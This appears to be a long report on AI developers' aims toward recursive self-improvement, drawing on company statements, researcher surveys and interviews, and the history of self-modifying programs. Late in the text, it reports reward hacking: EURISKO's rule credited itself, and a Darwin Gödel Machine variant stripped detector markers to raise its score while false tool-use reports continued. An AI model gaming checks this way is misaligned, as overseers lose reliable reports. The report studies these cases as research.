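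Taken alone, Favaro and Clark's essay from Anthropic is a forecast. They consider three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, which they think is unlikely. In the second, AI does most of the development work while people still choose the directions and judge the results. They think the evidence points to this one. In the third, which they call plausible, AI systems build their own successors.

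But Anthropic is itself part of this trend. Favaro and Clark write in the essay that it would probably be good to slow the technology down if that could be done effectively. They expect that Anthropic would slow or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. One company could pause immediately on its own, they write, but this would accomplish much less and would mainly change who is in the lead. Since Anthropic could stop and explains why it won't do so alone, it is in practice pursuing the technology, even if it has mixed feelings about where that leads.

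Delegating work to Claude doesn't by itself show that Anthropic aims to build a self-improving machine, because it may be an ordinary decision about productivity. An accounting firm can use coding agents without having that aim. If the June essay were the only evidence, "forecast" would probably be a better word than "aim".

In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the AI industry, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his close reading of the document, that "closing the loop" is the company's core business plan. He also reported that Anthropic claims its business will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. In June the phrase had described an uncertain future stage. If Mowshowitz is right, by October it described a plan that Anthropic was presenting to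 investors as a means to commercial success, which is a stronger commitment than a forecast.

This rests on a summary by one reader, Mowshowitz, who has strong views about the dangers of AI. "Closing the loop" could also describe a process in which people still supervise every round, which is well short of the full autonomy that Anthropic's definition of RSI requires. Anthropic seems to be trying to automate as much of AI development as it can, and to treat complete autonomy as something that may follow. It would accept a pause only if others paused too.

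### Google DeepMind and the investment case

Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, was asked about recursive self-improvement (RSI) in a May 2026 Axios interview, *DeepMind CEO*, and replied, "All the leading labs are quite focused on that." He expected clear gains in research speed but also warned of risks. He called the current situation "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents make engineers much more productive but the systems are not yet getting better on their own.

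Hassabis's remark does not establish that the whole industry is trying to build this technology. A laboratory can focus on something in order to build it, to guard against it, or both, and he had no authority to declare his competitors' aims. The remark is better evidence about DeepMind, since he was in charge there and mentioned a benefit he expected from the technology, but an explicit statement that DeepMind was building it would be stronger. He has since become Alphabet's chief scientist and left the daily running of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, so the remark may not describe the current management's priorities.

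Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, said at a UC Berkeley summit that recursive self-improvement (RSI) is "becoming a key component of the AI investment thesis", according to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*, which relays a report by The Information. He acknowledged that AI revenues "don't sustain the capital expenditures we're making so far", but thought it unwise to bet against the spending because "the makings of RSI" already exist. He compared RSI to steam engines that built the next steam engine.

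The argument is roughly that data centres don't currently earn enough from customers to cover their cost, but they could earn far more later if the AI running in them can develop much better AI. RSI is thus a reason to spend more than current sales can justify. Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company, spent $44.9 billion on capital projects in a single quarter of 2026, about double the amount a year earlier, and its free cash flow went negative for the first time. Sekhon himself warned of an "AI air pocket" in which the companies spend the money and the revenue never arrives.

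The Next Web overstated this when it concluded that the industry is spending a trillion dollars on machines that improve themselves. "A key component" implies that there are others. Google's cloud business had grown by 82% in the same quarter, with more than $500 billion of orders waiting, and those customers presumably want AI for office work and software whether or not it ever improves itself. Sekhon was also explaining why investors put up the money, not what DeepMind's researchers are trying to do. His remarks do show that RSI has become a selling point, which gives companies that sell it an incentive to deliver it.

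### Companies founded for the purpose

Some newer companies exist mainly to automate AI development. Recursive Superintelligence's name reflects this aim, and one of its researchers, Jeff Clune, states it in the title of his personal defence of the work, *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. He acknowledges real dangers and respects people who refuse to take part, but expects the technology to be "massively net beneficial".

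Ricursive Intelligence, which the former Google researchers Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini started in 2025, wants to use AI to design better chips, which would then train better AI to design the next chips. This loop is recursive, but no system in it edits its own code. Each cycle requires manufacturing new chips, so the loop would be much slower than one made entirely of software.

Jeff Dean left Google after 27 years to start Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, all of them senior Google researchers or engineers. The company wants to automate the research cycle from hypothesis through experiment to analysis. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*, it plans to automate large-scale machine learning experiments first and then apply the same approach across science and engineering.

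"Loop" here refers to that research cycle, which can repeat forever without making the system that runs it any smarter. Discovery Loop has therefore declared automated AI engineering as an aim, but RSI would also require using the results to improve its own research system. That would be an obvious step for a company whose experiments are about machine learning. Alphabet, Google's parent, is one of Discovery Loop's backers and will supply its cloud computing, so Alphabet is paying for automated AI research both inside and outside its own company.

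Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, opened a Recursive Self-Improvement Lab in June 2026 and gave it the job of "redesigning the AI development process itself with AI". The company wrote that its systems must turn from "static tools" into "autonomous researchers". It traces the programme to work with Oxford and Cambridge in 2024, in which a language model wrote and refined candidate methods for training language models. One result was DiscoPOP, a method for training a model to give the answers people prefer.

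These statements are all explicit, but like the early papers, they come only from people who took up the subject. The startups are good evidence that some accomplished researchers have this goal and can raise money for it, but they aren't evidence of how many others share it.

### xAI, Meta and Microsoft

Elon Musk sounds keener than most. In March 2026 he said that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" as xAI improved its Grok models, and that each model builds the next. He said the process was not yet fully automated but might be by the end of the year, and would be no later than 2027. His forecast is close to a plan, because he controls xAI and expressed no wish to prevent the outcome.

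Meta's public position is vaguer. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that the company had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". He said his aim was to give everyone a personal superintelligence, and he mentioned self-improvement as a sign that this was within reach. Self-improvement therefore counts as an expected, and evidently welcome, by-product of pursuing that aim.

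The Associated Press noted that some other major developers have not commented specifically on their plans for RSI. They may have no such aim, or they may prefer not to tell their competitors.

Microsoft comes closest to a refusal among the large companies. In a 2025 essay, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, set out a goal of "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that serves people. He wanted AI that is "carefully calibrated, contextualized, within limits", in contrast to "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy".

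A system that designs its successor without human involvement, and whose successor does the same, has a high degree of autonomy and no clear bounds. Suleyman's words therefore seem to rule out full RSI in Anthropic's strict sense, but they don't rule out automated AI engineering. Microsoft could have AI agents write its training code, run its experiments and propose improvements, with people approving each step, and the result could still fit his description of humanist superintelligence. Microsoft's disagreement with OpenAI may be smaller than it sounds, because Altman and Pachocki wrote that "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want" in the same document where they named an automated AI researcher as their first goal.

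### The reasons companies give

Companies rarely present self-improvement as good in itself. They give at least seven reasons for it:

- It would speed up research, which is the gain Hassabis mentioned.
- It could bring large benefits. OpenAI expects automated research to lower the cost of advanced intelligence so that people worldwide can use it. Discovery Loop thinks its approach could help with nearly all of the 14 "Grand Challenges" that the US National Academy of Engineering has identified.
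- Alignment may need it. Altman and Pachocki believe people will need AI systems to "iterate alongside us" to make enough progress. Pachocki adds that past advances in alignment grew out of general progress in AI. One of his examples is the practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, which became possible only when companies built models that reason in writing. Clune also hopes to use self-improvement to make AI development safer.
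- Defenders will need it. Pachocki calls this the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He expects dangerous AI agents to attack computer systems and pursue objectives of their own, and wants powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop those agents in real time.
- A company that doesn't do it will fall behind. Pachocki writes that focusing on RSI is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". OpenAI reasoned the same way around 2017, when it decided that it needed far more computing power to stay at the frontier and influence what AGI does to the world.
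- It will happen anyway. Clune considers self-improving AI inevitable and concludes that the best thing he can do is help to make it safe. Pachocki calls a growing role for AI in its own development "a natural conclusion of sustained technological progress".
- It suits a country with limited resources. Sakana AI compares it to the continuous improvement that made Japanese factories so productive, and hopes it will let Japan compete without matching the computing budgets of its rivals.

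The appeals to competition and inevitability depend on what other people do. If every rival verifiably stopped, a company that cared only about keeping up would have no reason to continue, but the expected benefits to medicine or science would be just as attractive. A company's reasons therefore affect what it would do under an international agreement, and when it gives several at once, it is unclear which one guides its decisions.

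### Investors, recruits and regulators

Companies make these statements to people they want something from, usually money, talent or permission, so a common worry is that they exaggerate. The claim to have a goal and the claim to be close to it need different evidence, because a company can exaggerate its progress while being honest about its goal.

In the United States, investors can sue over a material falsehood in an S-1, so a business plan in that document deserves more weight than the same plan in a blog post. The risk section is weaker evidence of a company's plans, because companies have an incentive to list every conceivable danger in case a shareholder later complains of not being warned. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That is a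 remarkable statement for a share offering, but it is poor evidence of what Anthropic intends. Mowshowitz thought that the company was, if anything, playing down the danger to look like a normal business.

The timing of announcements made outside formal filings gives some reason for suspicion. OpenAI published its targets for an AI intern and an AI researcher just as it completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise capital. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's essay on self-improvement appeared as the company, then valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to go public. This timing does not show that the aims are insincere, since a company that really planned to automate its research would want to tell investors so. It is a better reason to doubt the companies' target dates and optimism than to doubt that they intend to automate AI research.

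For example, Sekhon's admission that revenue doesn't cover the spending is easy to believe because it went against his employer's interest, but his claim that RSI will make the spending worthwhile served that interest, so it needs support from other sources.

Recruits can't sue a company for misstating its mission, but they soon find out what the work is. A laboratory that hired people to build self-improving AI and then assigned them to advertising would have trouble keeping them. Clune says openly that he wants recruits, especially "those who care about AI safety". This gives him a reason to emphasise safety, but little reason to claim a more dangerous goal than he has. A career move can be better evidence of someone's goals than an essay. Dean gave up a senior post at Google to automate machine learning research, although The Decoder suspected that other factors contributed to his departure,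 since Google had fallen behind its rivals in AI coding.

Companies have mixed incentives when they talk to regulators and the public. They may want to sound responsible and in control, but warning that their product could transform the world can also advertise it. Perrigo (2026) observed in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* that OpenAI and Anthropic warn of the dangers of self-improving AI while working to build it. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI did both over one holiday weekend. Someone could sincerely do both if they believed that the race is dangerous and that dropping out alone would achieve little. Because a company can warn about self-improving AI while still pursuing it, a warning isn't evidence that the company has given up that goal.

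Companies describe their goals more reliably than their progress. METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed what Anthropic wrote about the risks of automated AI research in a February 2026 report and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey whose sample size and framing were flawed. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

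Outsiders can usually check such claims only against what Toner and colleagues call "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". OpenAI has proposed a law requiring AI companies, including itself, to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement (RSI). This would make it harder for a company to tell investors that RSI is near while telling regulators that it is far off.

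## What surveys and interviews show about researchers' aims and expectations

Company statements come mostly from executives and chief scientists, who are a small part of the field. Two surveys of AGI projects and three sets of interviews cover more of it. They are fairly good evidence of what researchers expect and worry about, but poor evidence of what researchers want, because none was designed to count those who want machines to improve themselves.

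### Two surveys of AGI projects

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies threats to civilisation, published two surveys of AGI projects. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 active projects. Its update, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020), identified 72. The researchers looked for projects in the AGI field's journal and conference proceedings, in earlier surveys and on the web, then read what each project had published about itself, without questioning anybody.

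A project qualified if it had been active in the previous three years and either called itself an AGI project or was trying to build something that people regard as AGI. A new paper or an updated website counted as activity.

The number of projects barely grew between 2017 and 2020. The count rose 60%, from 45 to 72, but nearly all of the increase came from better searching. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues added Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When they used these to recount the projects active in 2017, they found at least 70.

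They left out projects that worked only on deep learning, the method behind today's language models, unless the project explicitly said it was trying to build AGI. There were too many deep learning projects to examine one by one. The list therefore includes OpenAI and DeepMind but not Google Brain, then Google's other big AI laboratory. Each project counts once, so DeepMind, one of the four largest, carries the same weight in the totals as He4o, one programmer's project on GitHub.

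For each project, the researchers recorded seven attributes: type of institution, whether the source code was open, any military connections, country, stated goals, engagement with safety, and size. The table gives the results for stated goals. The middle column covers 2017 again, but includes projects that the wider search found later. A project could state several goals, so each column adds up to more than the number of projects.

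| Stated goal | 45 projects in the 2017 survey | 70 projects active in 2017 | 72 projects active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit humanity | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| Advance knowledge | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| Benefit advanced beings, perhaps including the AI | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Make money | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Benefit ecosystems | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Benefit animals | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| None identified | 10 | 17 | 18 |

Advancing knowledge was the most common goal in the first survey, and benefiting humanity was the most common in the second. The order changed because the wider search found many more small companies, not because researchers changed their minds, since benefiting humanity also leads in the middle column, which describes the same year as the first. In 2020, 12 of the 15 academic projects listed advancing knowledge as a goal, while 26 of the 45 corporate projects listed benefiting humanity. Baum found the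 same pattern in 2017.

Only three of the 45 corporate projects gave profit as a goal, which is hard to believe. Fitzgerald and colleagues counted explicit statements and ignored the context, so having something to sell was not enough for a company to count as seeking profit. Some of their classifications are odd. They listed Xephor Solutions, an Austrian company, under profit because it wanted to help its customers "become innovation leaders in their field" and to bring AGI to businesses. They classified Graphen, an American company that advertised "enterprise-ready" products, as humanitarian because it wanted to "make an impact in real life". They recorded a third company's goals as unspecified, although it wrote that it had "no shortage of opportunities" to make money from its technology.

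The count is better evidence of how companies like to describe themselves than of why they exist. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledged this and warned that profit was probably a more common goal than their figures suggest. They also pointed out that a company might sell AGI to pay for something else it cared about more. GoodAI, a Czech company, wrote that building AGI was "not about making money", but a survey of public statements cannot verify such claims.

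### Self-improvement in the project entries

Self-improvement was not one of the seven attributes or one of the goal categories. The categories record whom or what the AGI is supposed to benefit, not how it is supposed to work, so a project that wanted a self-improving machine in order to cure diseases would have counted as humanitarian. The researchers did know about self-improving AI, because their review of earlier work describes a risk model, which Baum had helped to develop, of an AI that improves itself until it takes control of the planet.

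The 2020 survey has a written entry for each project, so it is possible to look for self-improvement there. It comes up in three entries:

- AERA, the Icelandic system that rewrites its own models, has a line about self-improvement under safety. Its developers had argued that certain design principles would make it easy to keep such a system safe while it improved itself.
- Omega, a project by Eray Özkural in Turkey, described its design as "open-ended, modular, self-improving". Its goals still went down as unspecified, because a description of a machine is not a statement of what the machine is for.
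- The Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design, appears in an appendix of inactive projects. The entry quotes his website, where he wrote that his main goal since about the age of 15 had been to build a self-improving AI smarter than himself, "then retire".

The last of these is the only plain statement of the aim in the survey, and the totals do not include it. Schmidhuber was also chief scientist of NNAISENSE, a Swiss company among the 72 active projects. Its entry does not mention his boyhood ambition and lists the company's goal as intellectual.

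Two of the 72 active projects (3%) have entries that mention self-improvement, but other projects were interested in it too. OpenCog's developers had planned for their system to rewrite its own source code, and Pei Wang had written a paper on how NARS programs its own behaviour, yet neither project's entry includes this. The entries are short summaries by people who were looking for other things.

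Interviews sometimes hint that researchers expect AI to build better AI. Scott Phoenix, a founder of the robotics company Vicarious, said in an interview that AGI would be "virtually the last invention humankind will ever make". Presumably machines would then do the inventing, and they might well invent better machines. But this is an inference from one sentence, and he may only have meant that AGI would be very useful.

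### How the 25 interviews worked

Fitzgerald and colleagues thought interviews might reveal aims that public statements do not. Field and colleagues have since done the largest of the three interview studies. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, from PhD students to professors. The rest were two researchers at big technology companies, two people at nonprofits and a startup founder.

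The researchers did not choose participants at random, and did not claim to. They found seven by searching for papers with phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", including papers by critics of the idea. They found eight through workshops at machine learning conferences, including a workshop on models that improve themselves without human supervision. They reached the remaining ten through professional contacts and by asking participants to suggest others, including people who might disagree with them.

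This is a sensible way to collect arguments, since people who have thought about a subject usually have more to say about it, but it is a bad way to estimate how common an opinion is. Of the 25 participants, 20 put the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. If everyone else among the 182 people invited disagreed, the share who agreed would be 11% (20 of 182). If they all agreed, it would be 97% (177 of 182). The true share is presumably somewhere in between, but the interviews cannot narrow it down, and the 182 were not a random sample of AI researchers.

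The bias could also go in either direction. Researchers who find the whole subject silly may have ignored the invitation, which would make the respondents more worried than researchers overall. People at frontier companies, who may know the most, may have declined for fear of revealing something confidential.

The definitions were also loose. Field and colleagues told participants that they meant AI systems "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". They kept the definition broad to avoid steering participants toward a particular scenario. But a good coding agent might meet it, so one participant could have been worrying about a slightly better version of an existing tool while another imagined a laboratory with no human staff.

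Field read the transcripts and worked out the themes himself. To chart who held which position, the researchers gave Claude the anonymised transcripts one at a time and had it classify each participant's view, with "unsure" as an option. They did not measure whether a second human reader would have sorted the themes the same way, and some of their totals are hard to reconcile. In their summary, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to reserve advanced research models increasingly for internal use. In the chart on the same subject, only half of the 20 people with a clear answer expected companies to keep such models internal. The questions may have differed slightly, but small differences between the study's totals do not deserve much weight.

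### What researchers expected

Seventeen participants described much the same path, in which AI first makes human researchers faster, then takes over parts of a project while people set the direction, and finally runs whole research projects by itself. A researcher at a frontier company thought a model that was really good at coding would already be "almost" very good at machine learning research. A professor predicted that people would become the bottleneck in the last stage, and that companies would try to remove them "by all means".

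Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement (RSI). Elsewhere in the paper, all but one participant acknowledge the possibility, which is another small inconsistency. In 16 transcripts, however, participants doubted on technical grounds that growth would be explosive. This group commonly thought that RSI could happen but that something might well slow it down.

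Participants mentioned computing power most often as a constraint, in 11 interviews. Data came up in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad, since models can already produce many ideas. A PhD student said this might be hard to learn because models tend to learn what is typical, while most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously. Human experts with decades of experience also struggle to identify the best ideas.

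The same student doubted that current language models could produce a paradigm-shifting idea, but expected AI to find ways to make the initial training of models significantly more efficient "within the next one or two years". This would be a valuable form of automated AI engineering.

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics' views varied more, and several saw major obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to overcome. There were exceptions, including a professor who described the work as a "humongous search" through the settings and design choices that affect a model, and saw no obstacle to automating what a PhD student does.

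Two earlier studies also asked about expectations. According to Field and colleagues, David Owen of the research group Epoch AI interviewed eight researchers in 2024 about the tasks in AI research and when AI might manage them. Jared Leibowich and colleagues gave five researchers a hypothetical scenario in which AI had fully automated AI research, and asked where the extra labour would speed up the work and where bottlenecks would remain. Because full automation was a premise of the second study, participants' willingness to discuss it is not evidence that they expected it, let alone wanted it. The three studies together cover at most 38 people.

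Field and colleagues also asked what evidence would change people's minds, and many of the answers were about coding. A professor at a Chinese university suggested 10,000 lines of entirely correct code, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building neural networks. A company researcher preferred to track the length of the tasks that AI can complete, using METR's measurements. The researcher thought this length was doubling about every four months and that five more doublings might bring it to 40 hours, or a working week. That would take 20 months, until about spring 2027. Another company researcher complained of an "all or nothing view", in which self-improvement isn't happening until one day somebody gets it working.

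These answers are more than a year old and predate developments such as OpenAI's announcement that it had built its research intern, so some participants may now have different expectations.

Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer about what companies would do with a model that could do AI research, half expected companies to keep it to themselves, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government. The reasons given for keeping it private included the wish to stay ahead of rivals and, in ten interviews, the shortage of computing power. A company that rents its computers to customers cannot use them for its own research, and a former company researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing might do research work worth $1 million in salaries. The most common argument that companies would release the model, also made in ten interviews, was that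 they need revenue and investors, so they can't afford to hold a good product back.

This is the closest the interviews come to evidence about aims, but it is indirect because the participants were predicting what their own or other people's employers would find profitable. The first argument still gives a company a strong commercial reason to want automated research for itself, regardless of what it says about curing diseases.

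### Worry is not the same as opposition

Field and colleagues asked participants how much automated AI research worried them compared with other dangers from AI. The main worry, in 18 transcripts, was that automated research would amplify every other danger. For example, if AI might help someone make a biological weapon, faster AI progress would make that possible sooner and leave less time to prepare. In 17 transcripts, participants feared that development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it.

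Six participants worried that whoever automated research first would gain a lead that others could not close, and six worried that people, including AI researchers, would lose their jobs or their relevance. Three mentioned commercial pressure to use the systems too soon. In their summary, Field and colleagues list the concentration of power among the concerns participants raised most often, but by their count it came up a third as often as the amplification of other risks.

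Twenty of the 25 participants think automating AI research is among the worst risks, but the interviews do not show that all 20 oppose it. Seven participants worked at frontier companies, and only five participants were not among the 20, so at least two of the seven were worried. A researcher might think automated research is dangerous and still want to build it, like the companies that warn about self-improving AI while working on it. Others might not want it and work on something else at the company.

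The interviewers first asked participants "What is your motivation?" and later asked whether they and their colleagues were worried or excited about automated research. Both questions bear on what researchers want, but the paper doesn't tally the answers to either, so it is unclear how many of the 25 hoped that automated AI research would succeed.

The interviewers asked whether participants could think of any red lines for automated AI research, and sometimes also raised a proposed treaty that would bar AI systems from autonomously copying or improving themselves. Participants were split, and even those in favour saw problems. Their views on red lines are not a substitute for evidence of what researchers aim for or expect.

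One problem is where to draw the line. A rule such as "No autonomous self-improvement" is close to what people fear but hard to measure. A score on a particular test is easy to measure, but a harmless system could reach that score and a dangerous one could fall short. A forecasting researcher at a nonprofit thought that a red line inevitably becomes "more decoupled" from the risk as it becomes more concrete. A loose definition of self-improvement could also include ordinary software, since programmers have long used programs to make other programs run faster.

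Enforcement is another difficulty. A company researcher thought it would be "a nightmare" to verify that everyone was following the rules, and some participants feared that enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Timing is difficult too, because governments could draw a line so early that it blocks useful work or so late that it is useless. A former company researcher made perhaps the best case for red lines while admitting that they are crude, calling them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

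Many of the sceptics preferred transparency measures, such as requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research. Field and colleagues write that almost all participants favoured such measures, but they give a count only for those who clearly preferred them to fixed thresholds, which was five. Several of the five brought up transparency without being asked.

A person can oppose a red line because it would be unenforceable and still hope that nobody crosses it. One company researcher went further and argued that a fixed limit might mean "actively harming ourselves" by banning future progress, perhaps over a capability that turned out to be "not that big of a deal". This researcher was arguing for being allowed to continue, but the argument is probably the closest thing to an endorsement of automated research in the published quotations.

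### Why companies and universities disagree

Every participant at a frontier company had thought about these scenarios and reported discussing them regularly at work, with encouragement from their superiors. Academics had often given the scenarios little thought. "I don't even think the majority of AI researchers even think about this problem", a PhD student said. If the student is right, asking whether most AI researchers want self-improving machines may reveal little, because most of them have no view.

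Participants explained the divide in several ways, with people at the companies pointing to their experience. A former company researcher said that insiders had watched AI improve for years while one argument after another for why it would stop proved wrong. That experience is a reasonable basis for expecting more progress but a weaker one for expecting an explosion, because fast progress with human researchers does not establish what will happen without them.

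Academics described a culture that rewards criticism. A professor said that in academia "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough", and the field has a decades-long history of broken promises. There is also a stigma around discussing self-improvement. A PhD student said that raising the subject risks getting "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher believed that academics avoid it for fear of losing funding. If so, published academic work will understate how many academics take self-improvement seriously. Anonymity should have made it easier for interviewees to speak freely, but a stigma can also stop people from thinking about a subject at all.

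More sceptical participants suspected that the companies were exaggerating because they answer to investors, whereas academics answer to reviewers. This explains press releases better than it explains the interviews, since an anonymous employee has little to gain from impressing investors who won't know who spoke. But employees may sincerely believe what their employer says in public, especially if they hear it at work every week.

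The two groups might also disagree because of self-selection, even if working at a company never changed anyone's mind. Some company participants said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the frontier companies. The four former employees had also worked at a frontier company, yet had mixed views about how clear the path is. This is slight evidence against the idea that experience settles the question, but four people is a very small sample, and some may have left because they had doubts.

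Researchers' views may depend as much on where they work as on who employs them. European participants described scepticism at home and a "completely different mindset" in Silicon Valley. The professor from China said that people there mostly regard an intelligence explosion as impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies concentrate on applications: "They just want to use AI to make some money." This is one of the few remarks in the interviews about what AI developers want rather than what they expect. But it is one professor's generalisation about a whole country's industry, and Field and colleagues rightly call their international comparisons speculative.

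## How far machines can program and improve AI systems: experiments and company records

Researchers have built programs that write or rewrite programs since the 1950s, but for decades the results were poor. They have improved quickly since 2025, mainly on tasks where a computer can score the outcome, though many of the most striking numbers come from companies' own measurements.

### Random changes and a rule that took credit

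McCarthy's complaint about altering a blueprint at random concerned an experiment by Richard Friedberg of IBM, published as *A Learning Machine* (1958). Friedberg simulated a tiny computer with a 64-instruction program and gave it tasks such as copying one bit from one place to another. A separate routine kept two candidate instructions for each place in the program. It ran the program repeatedly, credited the instructions in use when the answer was right, swapped out candidates with bad records, and occasionally inserted a new instruction at random.

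The machine learned a few very simple tasks, but Minsky wrote in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) that it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. An instruction is useful only in combination with others, so its individual record is a poor measure of its value. A program with one wrong instruction also tends to score no better than nonsense, so the scores didn't show when the routine was getting close to a working program.

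Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, built around 1980, made more sensible changes. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "look at extreme cases". Lenat stored the rules in the same format as the ideas they worked on, so a rule could modify other rules. Each rule had a numerical worth, and EURISKO favoured those with high values. It helped Lenat design a fleet that won a national space-battle game tournament in 1981, although he gave himself 60% of the credit.

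One of the rules that EURISKO wrote for itself soon reached nearly the highest possible worth score. Lenat eventually found that the rule was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the system recorded a valuable conjecture. Researchers now call this reward hacking, or raising a measured score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. A system that can change its own rules can do this by accident, because it keeps any change that raises the score.

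### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would guard against such changes with its requirement of proof. It would work like this:

1. The machine starts with an ordinary program for its task and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms describing its hardware, its own code, its surroundings and its utility, a number for how well things go.
2. The proof searcher looks for a theorem stating that switching to some new code now has higher expected utility than continuing to search. Expected utility is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
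3. If it finds a proof, the machine installs the new code, which may replace any part of the old machine, including the proof searcher.
4. The new version carries on from there.

The second step compares making a rewrite now with continuing to search, which includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. The machine therefore will not make a small improvement that ruins its chance of a big one. If the axioms are true, every rewrite it makes is worthwhile.

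Such a proof is hard to get. To prove that a new way of reading dates will help, the file sorter needs axioms about which documents its owner will receive, and nobody can supply those. Even with perfect axioms, the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, and some good rewrites have no proof. A new version that reasons from the same axioms is also hard to trust. It is safe only if those axioms never lead to a contradiction, and Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

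The sorter could test both versions on a thousand old files in a few minutes. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe the Gödel machine's practical successors as replacing proof with such tests. These successors lose the guarantee that proof gave and are again open to EURISKO's problem.

### Propose, run, score, keep

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a good example of the modern method. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that scores each version. A Gemini language model reads some earlier versions with their scores and proposes an edit. AlphaEvolve then runs and scores the edited program, and saves it for the next round if it does well.

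This is Friedberg's loop with two big differences. The proposals come from a model trained on a great deal of human code, so many of them are sensible, and the evaluator can reward partial success, as McCarthy had asked.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best known method, from 1969, needed 49. It wrote a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also sped up an operation used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The operation must have taken up only about a twentieth of that time. A Gemini model thus helped speed up the training of its successor, but Google benefits only when it trains the next Gemini, which in 2025 meant a wait of months.

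The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and others, applied the loop to an agent's own code, also in May 2025. It kept an archive of coding agents and picked one as a parent in each round. The parent read logs of tasks it had failed and proposed a change to its own harness. The changed copy then tried a set of coding tasks. It joined the archive if it still worked, even if it scored worse than its parent, because further changes to a mediocre agent can produce an excellent one.

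After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, up from 20%. On a second test, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model stayed the same, so all of the gains came from better tools and procedures. Results were clearly worse when the original agent did all the rewriting, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at making further improvements. Anthropic reports that models have since saturated SWE-bench.

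The system also cheated on one task. The researchers asked it to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool. One version removed the markers that the researchers' detector relied on, which improved the score but didn't stop the false reports.

The scoring method therefore matters at least as much as the proposals. Chen and colleagues rank scoring methods from formal verifiers, such as a program that checks proofs, down to a model's opinion of its own work, and find that the higher a method ranks, the stronger the demonstrated self-improvement. Without outside feedback, language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. This is an obstacle to automating the choice of research problems, because nobody has a checker for those choices.

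### An agent that improves research agents

Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI, a company that builds research agents, reported a more thorough experiment in September 2026. Their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives code, a score to improve and a fixed dollar budget. It edits the code repeatedly and submits the version it rates highest. The tasks include training models, solving hard optimisation puzzles and improving other agents' harnesses. The agent's grade is the average score of its solutions on hidden data.

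In the outer loop, another agent reads the earlier research agents and their grades, then rewrites the code of the best one so far. The rewritten agent replaces the original only if it gets a higher grade. Every agent gets the same budget, so none can get a higher grade by using more.

In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by the agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. This was the best of three complete runs, and the other two accepted two and four rewrites.

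The accepted changes are ones a good engineer might make. The first agent always builds on its highest-scoring solution and rereads its whole history at every step. The last agent divides its effort among five styles of attempt, from conservative to aggressive, and every five steps it continues its best solution in a different style. It also reads short summaries instead of the full history, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks.

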